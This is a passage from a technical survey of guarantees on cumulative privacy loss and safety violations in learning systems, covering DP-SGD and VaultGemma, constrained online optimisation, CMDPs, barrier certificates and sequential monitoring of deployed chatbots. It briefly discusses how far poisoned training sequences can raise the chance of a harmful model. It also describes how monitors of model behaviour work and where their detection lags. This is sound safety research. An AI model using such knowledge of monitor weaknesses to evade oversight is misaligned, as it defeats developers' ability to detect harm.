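Suppose only the first update uses Anna's record, which shifts the model by a distance s. If every later update is *contractive*, meaning that it never moves two models further apart, the shift cannot grow. Each update also adds fresh noise with variance σ², so after T updates, noise with variance Tσ² hides a shift of at most s. Feldman and colleagues measure the privacy loss by the Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence with a parameter α that sets how heavily rare, revealing outcomes count. This divergence is at most αs²/(2Tσ²), which shrinks as training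 continues. In a single pass over n records, the person whose record came first therefore loses only 1/n as much privacy as the person whose record came last.

Most training goes through the data many times, so Anna's record is used repeatedly. Altschuler and Talwar (2022) proved in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the privacy loss can still level off. They confine the model's parameters to a region of diameter D, moving them back to the nearest point in the region whenever an update takes them outside it.

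Their proof compares a run that includes Anna's record with one that does not, at a point T̄ updates before the end. The two runs may have differed for millions of updates, but their models are at most D apart, so the length of the earlier history no longer matters. Two sources of loss remain. The last T̄ updates may use Anna's record again, and this loss grows with T̄. The old gap of up to D may still show, but the noise hides it better as T̄ grows. The two balance when T̄ is about nD/(Lη), where n is the number of records, L the maximum length of a gradient and η the step size. The total Rényi loss is then at most proportional to

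αL²/(n²σ²) · min(T, T̄)

After T̄ updates, further training does not increase this bound. Altschuler and Talwar also construct a case in which the privacy loss matches the bound up to a constant factor.

Training may end before the privacy loss levels off. With 10,000 records, D = 1, L = 1 and η = 0.1, T̄ is about 100,000 updates, again up to a constant factor. That is ten passes over the data if each update uses one record, or 1,000 passes if each uses 100 records. Many developers would stop long before 1,000 passes.

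Shrinking the steps was a way to keep the total finite for the violations in the previous section, but here it can prevent the privacy loss from levelling off. If the step size shrinks as t^(−c), with c between 0 and 1, the bound keeps growing after the threshold, in proportion to T^c. Because the noise in this algorithm shrinks along with the steps, it takes longer to hide old differences.

None of this protection applies if outsiders see the intermediate models, because later noise cannot hide what an earlier model has already revealed. In federated learning, for example, many devices train a model together and usually share their intermediate updates. Feldman and colleagues say this sharing rules out their method. A developer who keeps releasing new versions trained on the same people's data has a similar problem, since an attacker can compare the versions.

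### Models that are not convex

The proof also requires a loss function that is *convex*, meaning shaped like a single bowl, and whose slope changes gradually. On such a function, small enough gradient steps are contractive, meaning they never move two models farther apart. Neural networks have loss functions with many valleys, so two nearby models on opposite sides of a ridge can move apart. Altschuler and Talwar thought convexity was probably essential.

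Later work shows that convexity is not always needed. Confining the model to a region of diameter D gives a finite bound, since two models in the region are at most D apart and the noise in the last update partly hides that gap. But the bound can be too large to be useful. With D = 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.01 per update, it allows a Rényi loss of 5,000α. *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (Asoodeh and Diaz, 2023) proves convergence without convexity or smoothness, but the result depends heavily on subsampling. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) points out that without subsampling, the result gives only the simple bound based on D.

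Chien and Li allow updates to move models apart, as long as the gradient changes continuously enough to limit how far. The privacy loss still levels off, but later and at a higher value than in the convex case. They say the constants in such bounds are inevitably large for neural networks, so the theorem may give little practical protection.

Hiding the intermediate models is not enough without some condition of this kind. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a loss function that makes the model store the evidence from every earlier update in its parameters, so the final model reveals exactly as much as all the intermediate models together. This does not contradict Chien and Li's theorem, which excludes loss functions without the required continuity.

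Ordinary neural networks probably lie between these cases. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) measures leakage by attacking the final model in non-convex settings. When the groups of records were large relative to the noise, hiding the earlier models gave no benefit. When the groups were small, the privacy loss settled below the usual bound but, unlike in the convex case, did not fall towards zero.

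### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy at its release in September 2025. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 100,000 updates in the technical report *VaultGemma*. They calculated it by adding up the privacy loss from every update with a more precise successor to the moments accountant, so the guarantee does not depend on the privacy loss levelling off.

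Subsampling accounts for much of this protection. Each update used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, drawn from a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, so a sequence would have appeared in about four of the 100,000 updates on average. If an attacker knew which four, the same noise would give an ε of about 25 instead of 2.

The guarantee protects one sequence, not one person or one fact. With an ε of 2, someone who thought it 10% likely that a particular sequence was in the training data could become up to 45% sure after studying the model. That is weaker protection than Sinha and McKenna (2025) suggest in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, where they say that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". Repetition weakens the protection further, because the guarantee counts repeated sequences separately and the training mixture could include a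 document up to seven times. For seven copies of one sequence, the combined ε can reach 14, which allows the odds that it was in the data to change by a factor of up to 1.2 million.

Google prompted VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and found that it never reproduced the next 50. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the non-private Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. The researchers could not check Google's training data, but the result fits the privacy guarantee, which is weak for text that occurs many times.

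The privacy also came at a considerable cost in performance, as the percentage scores of VaultGemma and two non-private models show.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older training recipe.

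### What carries over to other harms

Differential privacy gives some direct protection against other harms, because S in the definition can be any set of models, including the set of harmful ones. Suppose training has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful model. With VaultGemma's guarantee, one poisoned sequence could raise that chance to at most 0.74%. The guarantee is useless against 100 poisoned sequences, because the limit on the increase becomes a factor of e²⁰⁰. It also doesn't limit harm that comes from the training objective or from the data as a whole.

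The slow growth under advanced composition is harder to extend to safety violations because it depends on the average loss being much smaller than the largest possible loss. This has been proved for privacy, but the rule that each update may raise the chatbot's share of harmful answers by at most 0.01 percentage points doesn't guarantee a much smaller average. If the average rise were half the maximum, 10,000 updates would add 50 percentage points, and randomness would hardly change that total.

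A model's displacement could level off, as privacy loss does, if something kept pulling the model back. For example, if each update added at most 0.01 points but removed 1% of the rise so far, the total rise could never exceed one point. Damage that earlier versions have already done to users would not fade this way. Anna's privacy loss can shrink during training only because nobody has seen the earlier models.

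Developers could also set a budget for harm, subtract the harm each update might add, and stop when the budget runs out. The idea comes from privacy research. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares a whole system's privacy guarantee to a sum of money divided among its parts. *DP-MemView* (2026), which studies AI agents with long-term memories, shows that a system must correctly count the privacy loss from each release of information and also cap the total on every path it could take.

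Setting the charge for each update would be difficult. A developer can calculate privacy loss because it has an exact definition and the algorithm adds noise from a known distribution. Most safety violations have no such definition, and nobody knows the distribution of an update's effect on them. The developer would have to estimate each charge from tests, and underestimating every charge by 0.001 points would make the total charge ten points too low after 10,000 updates.

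## Bounds on total violation in online learning and constrained reinforcement learning

A developer who adds noise of a known size can calculate the privacy loss of each update in advance. But when a learner discovers its safety limits only by acting, the developer can't calculate its violations in advance, and the learner will exceed some limits as it learns. Theorists have still proved bounds on the total violation, which grows more slowly than the number of steps in many settings and levels off in a few. However, the proofs concern much simpler systems than large neural networks, and some of the bounds are too large to be useful.

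### Choosing before seeing the limit

*Online convex optimisation* models repeated decisions in which the learner sees the consequences of each choice only afterwards. In round t, the learner picks a point x_t from a convex set, one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. It then sees two convex functions, a loss f_t and a constraint g_t. It incurs the loss f_t(x_t) and violates the constraint if g_t(x_t) is above zero. For example, a factory might set its output every morning and learn the day's price and pollution limit in the evening.

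The cumulative violation after T rounds is

max(g₁(x₁), 0) + max(g₂(x₂), 0) + ⋯ + max(g_T(x_T), 0)

This is the strong measure, since rounds below the limit count as zero. The comparison for regret is the best fixed point in hindsight.

Some violation is unavoidable because the learner makes its first choice before it has seen any constraint, but it is less clear that the total has to keep growing. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) reports that the best known lower bound on total violation for all algorithms is of order √d, where d is the number of dimensions. This bound does not depend on T, so nobody has ruled out an algorithm with low regret and a constant total violation.

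Early work assumed a single constraint that the learner knew from the start, and allowed violations only to save computing time. *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (2011) showed that adding a simple penalty for violations to the loss is not enough, because either the regret or the violation can grow in proportion to T. Adjusting the penalty during learning gave a regret of order √T and a violation of order T^(3/4). A more cautious version reduced the total violation to zero, but its regret rose to order T^(3/4). In these totals, safe rounds can cancel unsafe ones. *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints* (Yuan and Lamperski, 2018) prevented this by summing the squared violations from unsafe rounds only.

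### Which benchmark a learner can match

Low regret means little unless we know which fixed points the learner is compared with. The most natural benchmark is the best fixed point that meets the constraint on average over the whole period, but no learner can reliably match it.

Suppose the factory chooses an output between 0 and 1 on each of 1,000 days. For the first 500 days, each unit of output earns 1 and adds 1 unit of pollution above the limit. From day 501, output earns nothing. Either new filters arrive and each unit of output removes a unit of pollution, or output stops affecting pollution. If the filters arrive, a constant output of 1 meets the limit over the whole period and earns 500. If they don't, the only constant output that meets the limit is 0.

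The factory can't tell before day 501 whether the filters will come. Suppose it has produced X units by then. If the filters come, it will have earned 500 − X less than the benchmark, and if they don't, it will be X units over the limit. These amounts add up to 500, so at least one is 250 or more. With T days instead of 1,000, at least one is T/4 or more, so no strategy can guarantee that both stay sublinear in T.

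*Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) proved this impossibility, and *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (2022) notes that it holds even for simple linear functions like the factory's. The 2009 paper also gives a weaker benchmark that a learner can match, and shows that no higher benchmark is attainable with a single constraint.

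Most later work avoids the problem by comparing the learner only with points that satisfy the constraint in *every* round, and assumes that at least one such point exists. In the factory's case, the only such point is an output of zero, with or without the filters. A factory that never produces anything then has zero regret and zero violation. This removes the impossibility, but zero regret now means much less, because this factory earned nothing when it might have earned 500. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) uses an intermediate benchmark that must meet the constraint over shorter windows of a fixed length.

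If the constraints are random draws from one fixed distribution, the benchmark can be more demanding. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) compares the learner with the best point that satisfies the constraint in expectation. It achieves regret of order √T and violation of order √T log T, but with this benchmark its measure of violation allows steps that satisfy the constraint with room to spare to offset steps that violate it.

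### A gradient step and a projection

*Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2024) obtains the same two rates for strong violation, with constraints that can change arbitrarily and a benchmark that satisfies all of them. The learner keeps a running total Q of its violations. In each round it takes a small step that reduces the current loss plus a weighted violation, where the weight grows as e^(λQ). The proof shows that e^(λQ) stays below a multiple of T, so Q is at most about ln(T)/λ, which is of order √T log T when λ is of order 1/√T.

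Because λ depends on T, the learner has to know T in advance, and the bound is the same throughout the run. In a run of a million steps, it is about 14,000, so it does not usefully limit violation in the first 100 steps. Sarkar and Sinha (2025), in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, therefore let λ shrink over time. After any number of steps t, the regret is then of order √t, and so is the violation, apart from logarithmic factors. For about the first four million steps, however, the explicit violation bound exceeds the total for a learner that violates the constraint as badly as possible in every round.

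Vaze and Sinha (2025), in *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation*, use the geometry of the constraints instead of a penalty. After each round t, their learner takes a short step in the direction that reduces the latest loss fastest. It then *projects*, moving to the nearest point that satisfies every constraint seen so far. The length of the first step shrinks as 1/√t.

Let S_t be the set of points that satisfy all the constraints up to round t. A new constraint can only remove points from this set, so the sets are nested, each inside the one before. In one dimension, S_t is an interval, and the learner starts each round inside the current one. If the new constraint leaves the learner a distance p outside the new interval, the interval has shrunk by at least p. These losses total at most the original length D, so if the constraint functions change by at most G per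 unit of distance, the total violation is at most GD, however many rounds there are. The exponential penalty does not use this geometry, and for some sequences its violation grows as √T log T even in one dimension.

In two dimensions, a constraint can cut a thin sliver off the set, so a violation may remove very little area or very little of the perimeter, but Balasundaram and colleagues showed that it cannot do both. If the cut has depth p and a much larger width w, the set loses an area of at least pw/2 and a perimeter of about p²/w, so the product of the losses is at least about p³/2, whatever the width. If all T violations are equally deep, each can remove at most a fraction 1/T of the area and of the perimeter, so p³ is at most proportional to 1/T², and p to T^(−2/3). The T violations then add up to order T^(1/3). If the width is small compared with the depth, the perimeter shrinks roughly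 in proportion to p, so the total of these violations is bounded.

The theorem bounds the total violation by 4GD·T^(1/3), which is useful even for short runs. After a million rounds, the bound is 400GD. A single round can add at most GD, so the average violation per round is at most 0.04% of that maximum.

Balasundaram and colleagues conjectured that the true total in two dimensions is a constant, but disproved this four months later in *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026). In their construction, the losses lead the learner round a circle from one chosen point to the next. Whenever it reaches a point, a new constraint cuts off a sliver containing that point and none of the others. After each full round, this repeats on a slightly smaller circle. There are about √T circles with about T^(1/4) points on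 each, and every violation is of order 1/√T, so the total is of order T^(1/4).

In d dimensions the lower bound is of order T^((d−1)/(2d)), which is T^(1/3) for d = 3 and approaches √T as d grows. Its constant shrinks extremely fast with d, so the bound is of little use for realistic runs in high dimensions. It also applies only to this algorithm, and another might do better.

Balasundaram and colleagues also report a new upper bound by Sarkar and Sinha, who proved that the same algorithm's violation is of order √T in every dimension. The proof uses *self-contraction*. A path is self-contracted if it never moves farther from any point it will reach later. Repeated projection onto nested convex sets traces such a path, which has finite length in a bounded region of fixed dimension. The gradient steps disturb this pattern, and the total length of T steps is of order √T. Balasundaram and colleagues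 describe the new bound as independent of the dimension d, whereas Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, states it only for a fixed dimension.

A learner can also accept more regret in return for less violation. In *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, Sinha and Vaze achieve regret of order T^β and violation of order T^(1−β), for any β from ½ to 1. With β = ¾, for example, violation grows only as T^(1/4), but regret grows as T^(3/4).

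### Safe episodes that hide unsafe ones

Much of the early theory of constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) used weak violation, a measure that can be zero even if half the episodes are unsafe.

Suppose a risky policy earns a reward of 2 per episode and exceeds the safety limit by 1, while a cautious policy earns no reward and stays 1 below the limit. Many algorithms enforce the limit with a *multiplier* λ, which is subtracted from the reward for each unit above the limit and added for each unit below. The risky policy is then worth 2 − λ and the cautious one λ, so the learner chooses the risky one whenever λ is below 1. Every unsafe episode raises λ and every safe one lowers it, so λ hovers around 1 and the learner keeps switching between the two policies.

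After 1,000 such episodes, the weak violation is zero and the strong violation is 500. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* to argue for the strong measure. Ordinary regret doesn't reveal the problem either, because the average reward of 1 equals that of the best policy within the limit. The policies meet the limit only on average, and the one in use when training stops may be the risky one.

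Strong violation can miss risky episodes too, because it depends only on each policy's expected cost. If a single policy chooses the risky course at random in half of its episodes, its strong violation is zero because its expected cost is within the limit. Only a limit that applies to the cost of every run would rule out the risky episodes.

### The value of a strictly safe policy

How small the violation can be depends largely on what the learner knows at the start. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, give the learner one *strictly safe* policy, whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. The learner first runs this policy to collect data. It then considers only policies whose estimated cost, plus an allowance for uncertainty, is within the limit. Among these it picks the one with the highest optimistic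 estimate of reward, so that it keeps exploring. With probability 1 − δ, no policy it runs in the T episodes has an expected cost above the limit, and the regret is still of order √T.

If a strictly safe policy exists but the learner does not know one, the total violation can still stay below a constant. Liu and colleagues tighten the limit by a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√t. Early policies may exceed the original limit, but the margins push later ones below it. Because this slack offsets the early excesses, the method bounds only the weak violation.

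The assumption that a strictly safe policy exists is called *Slater's condition*. Ignoring logarithms and unstated factors, the constant in the bound is H⁵S³A divided by the square of that policy's slack, for H steps per episode, S states and A actions, so halving the slack quadruples the constant. With 10 steps, 20 states, 5 actions and a slack of 1, the constant is four billion. One episode can exceed the limit by at most 10, so the bound is uninformative for the first 400 million episodes, when the total violation couldn't exceed four billion anyway.

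Zhu and colleagues bound the strong violation without assuming Slater's condition. Their learner's regret and strong violation are both of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, even if the constraint changes arbitrarily between episodes. If the constraint does change this way, the learner must be given the complete cost function after each episode, including the costs of actions it did not take.

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, count the excess in every state the learner visits, so a safe step cannot offset an unsafe one within an episode. Their learner has no safe policy to start from, which makes some violation inevitable. It treats each state as safe until it has evidence otherwise. It also works backwards from the unsafe states to find those from which every action might lead to danger. A self-driving car, for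 instance, has to slow down before it is too late to brake.

Total violation depends on how easily the learner can recognise an unsafe state. If a state exceeds the limit by c and the readings are noisy, the learner needs about 1/c² visits to detect this. Each visit adds c to the total, so the state contributes about 1/c before the learner avoids it, and S such states contribute about S/c. The total is therefore bounded if every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least a fixed amount. If the excess can be arbitrarily small, the worst case is an excess of about √(S/T), which the learner may never detect in T steps. The total is then of order √(ST), or about 4,500 for 20 states and a million steps. Xiong and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate.

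The upper bound also includes a constant of order S²AH², which accounts for learning how actions lead from one state to another. With the same 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, S²AH² is 200,000, far more than the 4,500.

### A margin that covers the errors

The FlexDOME algorithm of Zuo and colleagues keeps the strong violation nearly constant. Like the second method of Liu and colleagues, it tightens the limit by a shrinking margin. But when safe episodes cannot pay for unsafe ones, it is not enough for the margins to match the errors in total. The margin has to cover the error in each episode, at least from some point on. For episode t, the proof gives

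violation ≤ max(error − margin, 0)

Suppose the error is 3/t^(1/3) and the margin is 1/t^(1/6). At first the error is three times the margin, but the margin shrinks more slowly and overtakes it at episode 729. No violation occurs after that, so the total stays at about 71 however long training continues. Without a margin, the bound would reach about 45,000 after a million episodes.

In FlexDOME, the error from the starting policy shrinks as t^(−1/2), and one part of the optimisation error shrinks as t^(−1/3). The slowest errors to shrink come from limited data and from *regularisation*, which adds terms that discourage extreme policies and large multipliers. Both shrink as t^(−1/6), ignoring logarithms. Zuo and colleagues therefore shrink the margin at the same rate, with factors large enough to cover these errors. The regularisation is necessary because it damps switching between risky and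 cautious policies, which could otherwise cause violations that exceed the margin.

The margin also reduces reward in every episode. Margins of t^(−1/6) add up to about 1.2·T^(5/6), which is 120,000 after a million episodes, and the strong regret is of the same order. Other methods have strong regret that grows only as √T, but their strong violation also grows as √T, and their guarantees hold for an average of the policies. Two methods from 2024 whose policies also converge had strong violations of order T^0.93 and T^(6/7). Even FlexDOME's violation bound contains logarithmic factors, so it allows very slow growth.

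The table leaves out constants and, for the CMDPs, logarithmic factors. T is the number of steps for step-wise violation and the number of rounds or episodes elsewhere.

| Setting | Regret | Total violation | Growth of the violation bound if T rises 100-fold | Can safe rounds cancel unsafe ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, one known constraint (2011) | √T | T^(3/4) | 32-fold | yes |
| Convex, changing constraints, exponential penalty | √T | √T log T | more than 10-fold | no |
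| Convex, projection, two dimensions | √T | T^(1/3) | 4.6-fold | no |
| Convex, projection, any fixed dimension | √T | √T | 10-fold | no |
| CMDP, strictly safe policy known | √T | 0 | none | no |
| CMDP, strictly safe policy exists | √T | constant | none | yes |
| CMDP, changing constraints, no Slater's condition | √T | √T | 10-fold | no |
| CMDP, step-wise violation | √T | √T, or constant with a clear gap | 10-fold or none | no |
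| CMDP, FlexDOME | T^(5/6) | nearly constant | almost none | no |

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode. Its strong violation stayed almost flat while that of two rival methods kept growing, but it gave up a little reward. These runs used a margin 100,000 times smaller than the theorem's. The theorem's margin starts at 3.6·√(H³C), times a logarithmic factor, where C depends on the size of the problem. Even with C = 1 this is above 40, although no policy in these tests could have a safety score above 5. The margin would take at least 17 million episodes to shrink to the size at which the main argument of the proof begins. Until then, the proof bounds the violation in each episode only by its largest possible value.

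### What the theorems assume

Large neural networks break several of the assumptions behind these results. The projection argument requires convex constraints, but there is no reason to expect a network's safe parameter settings to form a convex set, and nobody can compute the nearest safe setting among billions of parameters. *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* allows non-convex losses. But as Sarkar and Sinha point out, its bounds grow as T^(3/4) and require Slater's condition and slowly changing constraints.

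The CMDP theorems avoid the need for convexity by treating every state separately, which works only if there are few states. For a language model, the state is the text so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of ten tokens. Once the number of states S exceeds the number of steps T, the bound √(ST) is larger than T and rules nothing out.

The learner must also observe how much harm it does. If the cost function stays fixed, as in the results of Liu, Xiong, Zuo and colleagues, the learner can average out noise in its observations. Aggarwal shows that this may be impossible if the constraint can change. Suppose the learner wants to set x as high as possible between 0 and 1. In one case, the limit is always ½, but each reading of it is off by ½ in a random direction. In the other, the readings are exact, but the limit itself jumps at random between 0 and 1.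 The learner sees the same data in both cases. If it chooses x, it falls ½ − x short of the limit in the first case and exceeds the limit by x/2 on average in the second. The best compromise is x = ⅓, which still means a regret or a strong violation of T/6 over T steps.

Noise matters much less if safe rounds are allowed to offset unsafe ones. Aggarwal's algorithm keeps the total excess over any unbroken run of rounds to order √(T log T), with regret of order √T. This guarantee suits an energy budget backed by a battery, but not a limit on injuries. Human raters and automatic classifiers also give noisy readings of how harmful a model's answers are. Aggarwal assumes that errors average to zero, but theirs may not, and a classifier that never flags a certain kind of harm leaves it out of the total.

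The constraint has to be correct and possible to meet. If two limits conflict, no point satisfies both, so the set the learner should project onto is empty. If the limit is wrong, the theorem bounds violations of the wrong limit. Slater's condition may be easier to satisfy, because a chatbot that refuses every request would probably stay well below most limits on harmful answers and could serve as the strictly safe policy that Liu and colleagues need.

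Some recent methods no longer require the number of states to be small. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) studies a learner that sees a situation, picks one of K actions, and predicts costs with any regression method, such as a neural network. In every round, it computes a new penalty just large enough to bring the predicted cost within the budget, instead of using a multiplier that carries over slack from earlier rounds. In simulations with a drone and a building's energy system, the strong violation was six to nine times lower than with older methods.

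The theory still requires Slater's condition, a cost function that the regression method can represent exactly, and actions that do not affect later situations. Its violation bound is of order √(KTR), where R is the sum of the squared prediction errors over T rounds. If the predictions keep improving, R grows slowly and the bound is sublinear. But if the average squared error never falls below 0.01, R is at least 0.01T, and the bound grows in proportion to T.

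## Limits that must hold at every moment, and mistakes that cannot be undone

A sublinear bound on total violation still lets a learner exceed its limit thousands of times, and a limit on expected cost lets a policy exceed it in some runs. Neither is good enough if one overdose or crash is too many. Theorists have proved stronger guarantees for such cases, including some that hold indefinitely, but only by assuming much more about the system, for example that the planner knows the possible costs of every action or that the agent can always ask a reliable mentor.

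### A budget for every single run

An *anytime constraint* requires the accumulated cost to stay within a budget at every step of every possible run. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car's fuel. A driver who runs out halfway is stranded, even if the car's average consumption is low or there is a petrol station at the end of the route.

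They also show how badly the usual constraints can fail, using an example roughly like this one. Suppose a patient may receive at most 100 milligrams of a drug. On the first day, half of all patients have an emergency that uses up the full 100. On the second day, the policy can give another 100 milligrams, which helps every patient equally. If the limit applies only to the expected dose, the policy can toss a coin to decide whether each patient gets the second dose. The average total is then 50 + 50 = 100 milligrams, but a quarter of the patients get 200.

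A better policy would give the second dose only to patients who had no emergency. Its average dose and benefit are the same, but nobody gets more than 100 milligrams. The two policies rank equally under the limit on the expected dose.

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of exceeding the budget, but not the size of the excess. Suppose 5% of patients have an emergency, and the constraint allows 5% to go over 100 milligrams. The policy can then give everyone the second dose. It could even give the emergency patients 1,000 milligrams if that did them slightly more good.

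To satisfy an anytime constraint, the policy has to depend on the running total. If it takes into account only that it is the second day, it must either withhold the second dose from everyone or risk an overdose. McMahan and Zhu therefore add the total to the state, so that "second day, total 0" and "second day, total 100" become different states. In each state, they allow only actions that would keep the total within the limit even in the worst case. An action can meet this condition today but leave no permitted action tomorrow, so the planner works backwards from the last step to rule out such actions. The result is an ordinary decision problem without a constraint, which standard algorithms can solve.

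This solution can be very slow because the number of possible totals may double at every step. With 15 steps there can be 32,768 totals, and the exact method took about a minute. The problem is *NP-hard*, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. It contains the knapsack problem, in which each step offers an item with a value and a weight, and the budget is the weight the knapsack can hold.

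With two budgets, even finding a policy that keeps to both is NP-hard. Suppose each step adds the next number in a list to one of two totals, and each budget is half the sum of the list. A policy that keeps to both budgets would split the list into two groups with equal sums, and finding such a split is another classic NP-hard problem.

McMahan and Zhu avoid this difficulty by rounding every cost down to a multiple of a small unit, which leaves far fewer possible totals to consider. With 100 steps and a unit of 0.01, the rounded total is at most 1 below the true total. The resulting policy gets at least as much reward as the best policy within the budget, but it may exceed the budget slightly. When they allowed it to exceed the budget by up to 10%, they could plan 100 steps in about two seconds.

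A planner that must never exceed 100 can use the same method with a smaller budget, such as 99. This can greatly reduce reward, because the smaller budget rules out a valuable action whose cost is exactly 100. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) avoids the problem by rounding rewards instead of costs. With one budget, this method never exceeds the limit, earns almost as much reward as the best policy, and runs in polynomial time. No such method exists for chance constraints or for two budgets, unless NP-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time.

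The idea also works with neural networks. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining safety budget to the state and leaves the learning algorithm largely unchanged. But a learner may exceed the budget while it is still learning how much of it each action uses, and McMahan and Zhu leave open how to avoid this. The method in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is designed to keep every policy within the limit during training, with a chosen level of confidence. "Anytime" refers to the updates, and the limit is again on expected cost, so single runs can still exceed it.

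### A danger score that rises slowly

Engineers often cannot rule out danger in every run, because a large enough gust of wind can push any car off the road. They can still bound the chance that this happens at any time during a run. A *barrier certificate* is a danger score B, calculated from the system's state, that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, use the following result. If B rises by at most c per step on average, whatever the current state, then

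Pr[the system reaches an unsafe state within T steps] ≤ B(start) + cT

With B(start) = 0.01 and c = 0.00001, the bound is 0.11 after 10,000 steps. After 99,000 steps it reaches 1 and is no longer informative. With c = 0, it stays at 0.01.

The proof uses the score at the moment the system first reaches an unsafe state or after T steps, whichever comes first. The expected score at that moment is at most B(start) + cT, because each step adds at most c on average. The score is at least 1 in runs that reached an unsafe state and at least 0 in the others, so its expected value is at least the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps.

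In the chatbot example, B could be the share of harmful answers divided by 1%, if we regard 1% as unsafe. A chatbot that starts at 0.01% then has a starting score of 0.01. Suppose each update raises the share by at most 0.00001 percentage points on average. Then c = 0.00001, and the chance that the share reaches 1% at any time during 10,000 updates is at most 11%. A single update may raise the share by much more than this, as long as the chance of a fall keeps the average change within the limit.

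A process that is never expected to rise is called a *supermartingale*, and the result for c = 0 is a case of *Ville's inequality*. If a supermartingale M is never negative and starts at M₀, then

Pr[M ever reaches λ] ≤ M₀/λ

With c = 0, the bound holds over unlimited time, even if the steps depend on one another. But Jagtap and colleagues point out that c = 0 presupposes a stable system whose random disturbances vanish at its resting point. A chatbot that gives no harmful answers, for example, cannot improve, so its expected rise in harm is zero only if no update ever makes it harmful. Real training doesn't guarantee that. If the disturbances persist, c must be positive, and the bound grows with T, as the union bound does.

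*On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) explains that barrier certificates are useful because calculating the exact probability of staying safe is often too slow. The engineer still needs a model of how the system moves, and must show that the score rises by at most c from *every* state. This can be feasible for a robot with known mechanics. Nobody has a comparable model of how training updates change a chatbot's answers, and testing the updates a developer happened to make would not establish the bound for all the others.

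### Watching a deployed model for as long as it runs

Ville's inequality is easier to use for monitoring because it needs no model of how the system changes. If a developer tests a chatbot every day, the chances of a false alarm add up, just like the chances of wrongly passing an update. Stricter tests would help, but *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) notes that the thresholds would have to keep getting stricter as monitoring continued.

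*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) constructs a monitor whose chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, however often the developer checks it. The monitor compares the model's errors after deployment with its errors before deployment, plus a tolerance. Because this baseline is fixed, the monitor can also catch bio-creep.

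Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe such a test as a series of bets against the model. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. After each answer, it multiplies its wealth by

1 + λ(z − ε)

Here z is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, ε is the permitted share of harmful answers, and λ is the size of the bet. The monitor must set λ before z is known. With ε = 1% and λ = 1, a harmful answer multiplies the wealth by 1.99 and a harmless one by 0.99. If the true share is 1% or less, the wealth isn't expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the developer can raise the alarm at 20.

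If the true share is 2%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 770 answers. But if the share is 1.1%, the alarm takes about 61,000 answers, even with the best choice of λ. The wealth also shrinks while the model stays within the limit. After 1,000 answers at the permitted 1%, it has typically fallen to about 0.05, and a later rise to 2% then takes about twice as long to detect. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step, so that earlier good answers do not delay the alarm. The guarantee then covers the average time until a false alarm instead of the chance of ever having one.

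The guarantee covers only false alarms. The monitor also needs someone to judge whether each answer was harmful. Even when it works as intended, it raises the alarm only after the chatbot has given harmful answers, about 15 of them in the example with a share of 2%. This may be acceptable if the answers are rude, but not if one of them could cause a catastrophe.

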